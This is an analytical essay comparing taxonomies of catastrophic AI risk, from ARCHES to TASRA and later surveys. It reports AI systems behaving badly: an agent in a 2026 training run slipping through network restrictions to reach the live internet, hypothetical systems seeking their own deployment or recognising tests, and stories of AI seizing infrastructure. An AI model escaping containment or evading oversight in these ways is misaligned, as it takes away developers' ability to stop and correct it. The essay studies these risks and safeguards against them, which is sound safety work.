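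They call this a *release event*. The team might let the system out by mistake, enabling someone else to deploy it. Critch and Krueger compare this to a meltdown at a nuclear power plant, where someone is responsible for the accident but nobody caused it on purpose. Hackers might steal the code, or a military or terrorist group might take it by force. The thieves may not know that the system is prepotent or misaligned, so they could deploy it thinking it useful. A running copy might also develop the goal of being deployed and find a way to achieve it.

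Guards and passwords can keep thieves away from the code, but a running system is already past them. The team also can't learn much about the system without letting it do something, so testing how dangerous it is carries some of the same danger. A team that suspected the system was very dangerous might do better to delete it than to study it.

In a *conversion event*, the developers deploy a system that is not yet MPAI, and something they did not intend turns it into MPAI. They may have failed to control how people or other systems interact with it. Alternatively, the system may stay the same while humanity becomes less able to cope. For example, people might at first be able to clean up an automated industry's pollution or shut the industry down, but then lose the equipment and cooperation they need for both in a war. If the industry carries on as before, it could become MPAI without anyone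 changing its code, because ARCHES defines prepotence by whether humans can stop a system and misalignment by whether they can survive it.

Critch and Krueger propose giving well-meaning developers ways to recognize and prevent harmful uses of their inventions. This would help more with theft and careless use than with war, which an AI company can hardly prevent. But the company could design its systems to scale back when people become more vulnerable. Critch and Krueger's description of the war case suggests this approach, since the system becomes MPAI partly because it does not adjust to humanity's weaker position.

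One research direction in ARCHES would make a stolen system safer by having it consider that it might be a copy in the hands of hackers. A system that thought it might be in a test would also have more reason to obey a command to shut down. But this works only while the system is unsure, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing tests.

An incident at OpenAI offers a limited present-day comparison. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in a training run was working on a search task with a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case, the argument for why the work was safe, had relied on the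 model having no access to the live internet and on monitoring to detect any successful attempt to reach it. Training resumed on 1 October, after eleven days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

The incident resembles type 1d only in that a system got past a barrier its developers were relying on, without an outside attacker. It was not an MPAI event, because people could and did stop the model, and its internet access did not threaten human survival. The incident also does not show that the agent had its own deployment as a goal.

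OpenAI set out its safeguards in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

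Removing the connection protects better than filtering it, because a filter has to block every route. The 35-second limit is less reassuring, since the clock starts only when someone gives the order. It also doesn't stop a stolen copy running on other people's computers. OpenAI said this pause came "at a real competitive cost," Constantin reports. A development race could therefore make type 1d more likely, because a company that expects its rivals to keep working has a reason to resume early or not to pause at all.

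### Voluntary deployment

In type 1e, the developers permit the deployment themselves. Critch and Krueger give three possible reasons:

- *Indifference.* People who do not care whether humanity survives deploy a powerful system to pursue something else they value, and extinction is an inevitable side effect.
- *Malice.* A military or terrorist organization develops MPAI to threaten particular enemies, in the mistaken hope of controlling it.
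- *Confusion.* Developers who would not normally ignore or threaten human welfare come to believe, through morally confusing arguments, that they should deploy MPAI. The arguments might come from indifferent or malicious people, or from an AI system.

ARCHES considers a scenario in which most of the field has already found easy ways to align powerful systems, and existing systems are safe from theft. Type 1e could still happen. Alignment methods help developers who want their systems to keep people alive, but developers who are indifferent to that need not use them for it, and might even use them to make a system pursue their own goal more reliably. Protection against theft wouldn't prevent this either, because the people deploying the system are the ones who built it.

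Better alignment would probably help somewhat with the other two motives. An organization that wants to threaten its enemies would have reason to use methods that keep its weapon under its control. Humanity as a whole might then survive, even if the result was terrible for those enemies. Aligned AI systems should also be less likely to persuade developers to cause a catastrophe, though other people could still persuade them.

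ARCHES proposes preventing misguided people from developing and deploying powerful AI. Some of the same measures would also protect nearly prepotent systems from thieves. But developers who have decided to deploy MPAI will not adopt safeguards to stop themselves, so colleagues, other companies or governments have to act.

Two of the report's research directions suggest ways to prevent such a deployment. One would give several people shared control over whether a system runs, for example by requiring a password from every member of a committee. A confused or malicious member could then not start the system alone, although this would not help if the whole committee agreed to start it. The other would identify what a group needs to build prepotent AI, so that regulators know whom to audit.

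Regulators would have to keep such criteria up to date. A member of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If that continues, a group too small to attract an audit one year could have enough hardware to warrant one the next.

Voluntary limits on capability, such as those OpenAI proposes, would not fill this gap. Altman and Brockman describe giving up superintelligence rather than surrendering human control as "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make," but the developers in type 1e would refuse to make it, or would make it and then break it.

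## Can the five types be told apart, and how have later taxonomies redrawn them?

The decision tree in ARCHES assigns every case exactly one type, because the first yes answer determines the type and cases with no yes answer fall under the last type.

This does not make the types informative. When a single team is responsible, the type depends on whether the team missed the prepotence, whether it missed the misalignment, and whether the deployment happened without its permission. Of the eight possible combinations, Type 1b covers four, 1c covers two, and 1d and 1e cover one each. If thieves steal and deploy a system that its developers wrongly thought harmless, the event is therefore classed as 1b, and the label does not show that security also failed.

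The tree also works only if each question has a definite answer. Four cases show where this condition fails. Three of them come from ARCHES, but the analysis does not.

### Four hard cases

In the ARCHES example of type 1a, Group A's system becomes prepotent by picking up an algorithm that Group B has published. If this surprises Group A, the event also fits type 1b, unrecognized prepotence. The choice between 1a and 1b depends on whether Group A was responsible for the result. The ARCHES tree says that 1a requires that no team was "primarily responsible," but the discussion of 1a requires only that no team was "solely responsible." Group A built almost all of the system, so it could be primarily responsible without being solely responsible. Nearly every modern AI system would also meet the "solely" condition, because developers routinely use algorithms that other people published.

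Critch and Krueger seem to expect some overlap. They suggest that Type 1a may be the better description when developers are too poorly coordinated to agree on whether their technology will be prepotent or misaligned. Group A would need the remedies for both types.

It is also hard to classify a team that thinks there is a 10% chance its prepotent system is misaligned, deploys it anyway and turns out to have a misaligned system, because it is unclear whether the team failed to recognize the misalignment. In the main example of type 1d, developers only "suspect" that their system is prepotent and misaligned, and Critch and Krueger treat them as having recognized the danger. By that standard, the 10% team also recognized it, and the case is 1e because the team deployed the system voluntarily. If recognizing misalignment means believing the system is misaligned, the team belongs in 1c, with developers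 who overestimate how well aligned their system is. But the team may not have overestimated anything, since 10% could have been the correct figure. It took a gamble, and better methods of detecting misalignment would help only if it was willing to act on the results.

ARCHES does not set a threshold that would settle whether the event is 1c or 1e. It would be 1e with a cutoff of 5% and 1c with a cutoff of 50%. Even with a cutoff, a team may not have a single estimate to compare with it, since half its members might say 1% and the other half 19%.

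ARCHES illustrates malice, under type 1e, with a military or terrorist organization that wrongly hopes to control its MPAI. If the organization expects to be able to switch the weapon off, it has failed to recognize that the weapon is prepotent, so the case is type 1b. If it knows it can't stop the weapon but expects its own side to survive, it has failed to recognize the misalignment, so the case is 1c. Neither case is classified as 1e, because the questions about recognizing prepotence and misalignment come before the one about permission.

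The example does fit 1e if the organization knows the system would kill everyone, keeps it as a doomsday threat and eventually carries that threat out. Strictly applied, 1e covers only people who know they are making the Earth unsurvivable. Even indifferent developers may not qualify, because people who do not care whether humanity survives have little reason to find out whether their system would kill everyone. Critch and Krueger may have placed the example in 1e because of its remedy, since keeping powerful AI away from dangerous people makes sense whatever those people believe about it.

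Type 1d has a similar mismatch. Critch and Krueger limit their examples to events that the developers foresee, since 1b and 1c cover the rest. Yet in one example, a deployed system becomes MPAI because a war has left humanity less able to cope with it. Few developers would foresee this at deployment, so the example fits 1d only if they recognized the danger during the war but could no longer do anything about it. If they never recognized it, the event would be 1b or 1c. ARCHES also mentions developers who fail to control how people and other systems interact with theirs. This is even harder to fit into 1d, because well-meaning developers who foresaw the result would probably have added the controls.

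### Whose purpose counts

Similar difficulties had come up before ARCHES. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorted AI systems by how and when they became dangerous. The cause could be deliberate action, a mistake, the environment, or changes the system made to itself. Each could operate before or after deployment, which gives eight pathways. Examples of deliberate action are a janitor who sabotages the software during development and a hacker who, after deployment, reverses the sign of a system's objective so that it tries to cause as many cases of cancer as possible instead of curing it. The environmental pathways include an AI program received in a signal from extraterrestrials and a cosmic ray that flips the bit that keeps a system friendly.

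Yampolskiy considered deliberately malevolent design the most important problem, because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault. In ARCHES, malice is only one of three motives under the last type. ARCHES also gives timing less prominence, using it to subdivide some types but not to distinguish one type from another.

The two schemes also differ over whose purpose matters. Yampolskiy describes researchers testing an unsafe system in a secure laboratory, with no intention of deploying it, until hackers or campaigners for machine rights help it escape. He classifies this as on purpose because the people who free the system mean to do so. ARCHES classifies a very similar case, in which the system is stolen, as involuntary because the developers did not agree to it. Its focus on developers suits its readers, but it means the thieves' motives do not affect the classification.

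Yampolskiy acknowledged that problems can enter both before and after deployment, and that most of them could go in several of his categories. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, call his taxonomy useful but not exhaustive, because it presumes that the creators of a system share one intention. If several systems built for different purposes cause harm together, there may be no such intention. This objection is largely fair. Yampolskiy did note that a group of AI systems may be dangerous even if each member is safe, but he put this under changes that systems make to themselves, a category that fits poorly with a stock market crash caused by many companies' trading software.

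### From extinction to societal harm

Critch wrote TASRA ("a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI") with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also works at CHAI. Like ARCHES, TASRA uses a decision tree whose first question is whether any one group was responsible. Critch and Russell compare the tree to fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure and keep branching until they have covered every possible cause.

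| Type in TASRA | When it applies | Closest type in ARCHES |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is primarily accountable for creating the AI | 1a |
| 2. "Bigger than expected" | The creators expected no major impact on society | 1b, plus accidental leaks from 1d |
| 3. "Worse than expected" | The creators expected a major impact but no substantial risk | 1c |
| 4. Willful indifference | The creators expected a substantial risk but did not intend harm | 1e, indifference |
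| 5. Criminal weaponization | The creators intended harm and were not acting for a state | 1e, malice by terrorists |
| 6. State weaponization | The creators intended harm and were acting for a state | 1e, malice by a military |

The biggest change is that TASRA covers any harm on the scale of a whole society, not only extinction. In one of its stories, a chatbot that gives advice about stress becomes popular with more than half of adults aged 20 to 30. It often suggests getting some distance from the source of the stress. When whole groups of friends receive the same advice, many of them leave their jobs or colleges together. This is a "bigger than expected" impact, but nobody dies and people could stop using the chatbot.

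The wider scope lets people apply the types to past events. Critch and Russell class the 2010 flash crash as Type 1. It wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, but people were able to reverse the damage. The ARCHES types can't be checked against past events, because every case would end in extinction. The drawback of the wider scope is that the types no longer separate the most severe cases from the rest. An event's type doesn't depend on whether humanity could reverse the damage, although that matters more than almost anything else about the event.

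Critch and Russell consider a taxonomy useful only if it helps people identify new risks or helpful interventions. They point out that an exhaustive taxonomy can fail to do either. For example, sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case without being useful in this sense.

Their own types do fairly well by this standard. For Type 2, they suggest designing systems to behave more cautiously when many copies are running. A bot that persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park does no harm, but a million copies could send a million people there at once. For Type 4, they recommend outside audits and AI systems that people can understand well enough to audit. For Type 5, they suggest scrambling a program's code so that criminals can't remove its safeguards, although the methods with the strongest theoretical basis were too slow to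 be practical in 2023. For Type 6, they make a more speculative suggestion, which is to build AI tools that help hostile countries find terms both can accept.

TASRA also handles most of the hard cases better. A 10% chance of killing everyone is clearly a substantial risk, so the team that accepts it falls under Type 4, though "willful indifference" is a harsh description of people who may have worried a great deal. A military that wrongly thinks it can control its weapon still intends harm on behalf of a state, so it belongs under Type 6. The war that turns a deployed system into MPAI is also easier to classify, because the type depends on what the developers expected, not on whether they gave permission. Group A is as hard to classify as before, since it could belong under Type 1 because two groups contributed to the result, or under Type 2 because its system had a much bigger impact than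 expected.

TASRA achieves this clarity partly by dropping involuntary deployment as a type. In its example of a leak, a social media company generates artificial hate speech to train its filters, and the collection accidentally gets onto the internet. Critch and Russell put this under Type 2 because the company did not expect the material to affect society. But the company mainly failed to keep the material secure, and better predictions of its impact would have helped only by giving the company a reason to guard it more carefully. TASRA discusses theft by people who want to cause harm under Type 5, even though the tree refers to the intentions of the AI's creators, not the thief's.

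Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other types do not cover everything. That is sensible, but it means Type 1 may include cases with little in common. One of its main examples is their version of the production web, in which automated companies come to trade mainly with each other. These companies may not qualify as prepotent under ARCHES, because in the best ending people shut them down, though doing so brings decades of hardship and perhaps famine.

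### Starting from the intent to kill

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Critch and the University of Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, returns to the most extreme outcome, omnicide, which means the killing of all or almost all humans. They wrote it for people in policy debates who ask how AI could possibly cause omnicide. They first separate unintentional from intentional omnicide, then divide the intentional cases by whether states, institutions, individuals or AI itself intended to kill. A case that fits several classes goes into the first one it matches.

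Neither this paper nor TASRA lists ARCHES among its references, so the claim that their trees descend from the one in ARCHES is an inference from their shared author and similar form. The inference is stronger for TASRA, which begins with almost the same question and keeps much of the same order, whereas by 2025 the opening question had changed completely.

This reclassifies several cases. Indifferent developers deploy voluntarily in ARCHES, but the 2025 taxonomy classes the deaths they cause as unintentional omnicide because killing people was not their goal. In its main story of unintentional omnicide, robots gain legal rights and come to outnumber human voters and consumers, and their economy covers farmland with solar panels because agriculture is less profitable. Many people accept the result as an inevitable side effect of progress, and most of those who remain starve. The taxonomy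 therefore groups people who foresee mass death and carry on with people who don't know what they are doing, though stopping the two groups would take very different measures.

Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people, following the legal doctrine of transferred intent. If a military loses control of a weapon and it kills everyone, that is therefore intentional omnicide, whatever the military believed about the weapon. Critch's flash war, which fits type 1a in ARCHES, would count in this taxonomy as intentional omnicide by states, because the weapons existed to kill people.

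The 2025 taxonomy also covers what ARCHES calls hazardous deliverables, which ARCHES deliberately leaves out. These are weapons and other dangerous technologies that people develop with AI's help. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about institutions, a robotics company at war with its government releases a lethal pathogen. It keeps the vaccine to protect its employees and to bargain with, but the negotiations fail and most of humanity dies. The company's AI need not be prepotent, because the pathogen causes the deaths.

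The class for AI's own intent departs most from ARCHES, which treats humans as the "primary seat of agency" and tries not to rely on AI systems having intentions. The scenario many people think of first, an AI that decides to kill everyone, fits easily into the new class, but using the class requires judging what an AI system intends.

Critch and Tsimerman's story shows how difficult that can be. Two AI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots, and win a war with the help of human supporters. The systems later harvest the remaining humans and the rest of the biosphere for building materials and fuel. One could call this intentional killing, or say that the systems wanted materials and were indifferent to the deaths. The human supporters also meant to kill people in the war. If the war counts as part of the omnicide, the rule of choosing the first matching class might attribute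 the omnicide to humans instead.

For an AI developer, the taxonomy's biggest weakness compared with ARCHES is that it doesn't distinguish cases by what the developer knew. It classes unrecognized prepotence, unrecognized misalignment and most accidental releases together as unintentional omnicide. A company trying to avoid causing a disaster would learn more from ARCHES, which separates them.

### Surveys that record several properties

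Broader surveys classify each risk by several properties at once. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a database that by March 2026 contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The team started from Yampolskiy's taxonomy and revised it until it could accommodate the risks they had collected. The revised taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. Each property also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases.

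The largest group, 18% of the risks, comes from intentional human actions after deployment. This includes misuse by customers and other outsiders, for which ARCHES has no separate type. If a customer deliberately turned a product into MPAI, the event could be type 1b, 1c or 1d depending on what the developers had foreseen, regardless of the customer's intentions. The repository's second taxonomy sorts risks into seven areas of harm, from discrimination to failures of AI safety.

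On the other hand, the repository's three questions do not distinguish a team that underestimates its system's power from one that misjudges the system's goals. Both errors would probably be classified as unintentional harm by an AI system after deployment. The questions also do not cover how many parties were involved. Slattery and colleagues include TASRA in the database but code none of its risks as having an "other" cause, even though its first type is harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. They have a category for risks from several AI systems interacting, but found such risks in only 7% of the documents, so the danger that ARCHES lists first is still rare in other taxonomies.

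Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether independent users would classify new risks consistently. It would be worth testing this for the ARCHES types too, since careful readers could disagree about all four hard cases. The repository's main reference list and table of included documents contain TASRA but not ARCHES. This may be because the selection rules required documents to focus primarily on classifying risks, and most of ARCHES is about research directions.

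Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, goes further and describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- *Intent:* whether anyone means to cause the harm.
- *Competency:* whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful.
- *Entity:* whether the risk comes from humans, AI or both.
- *Polarity:* whether one agent or several are involved.
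- *Linearity:* whether the harm follows a direct path or arises through feedback and cascading failures.
- *Reach:* whether the harm extends beyond those taking part in the activity.
- *Order:* whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

Chin cites TASRA and Yampolskiy but not ARCHES. The scheme has an advantage for cases like Group A's because it lets an event be classified as both unintentional and involving several agents, without having to choose one as the main point. It also covers a war that breaks out because countries are racing to develop AI. Such a war would fall outside the five types if it were fought entirely with ordinary weapons.

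More dimensions also mean more judgments to dispute. Chin rates the reach of a sudden AI takeover as internalized, meaning the harm falls mainly on those directly involved. But Chin's own example ends in human extinction, which would kill billions of people who had nothing to do with the system. None of the seven dimensions covers whether the developers understood what they had built or agreed to release it. A laboratory whose dangerous system was stolen could therefore have the same profile as one that released the same system believing it was safe, although the first needed better security and the second needed better tests.
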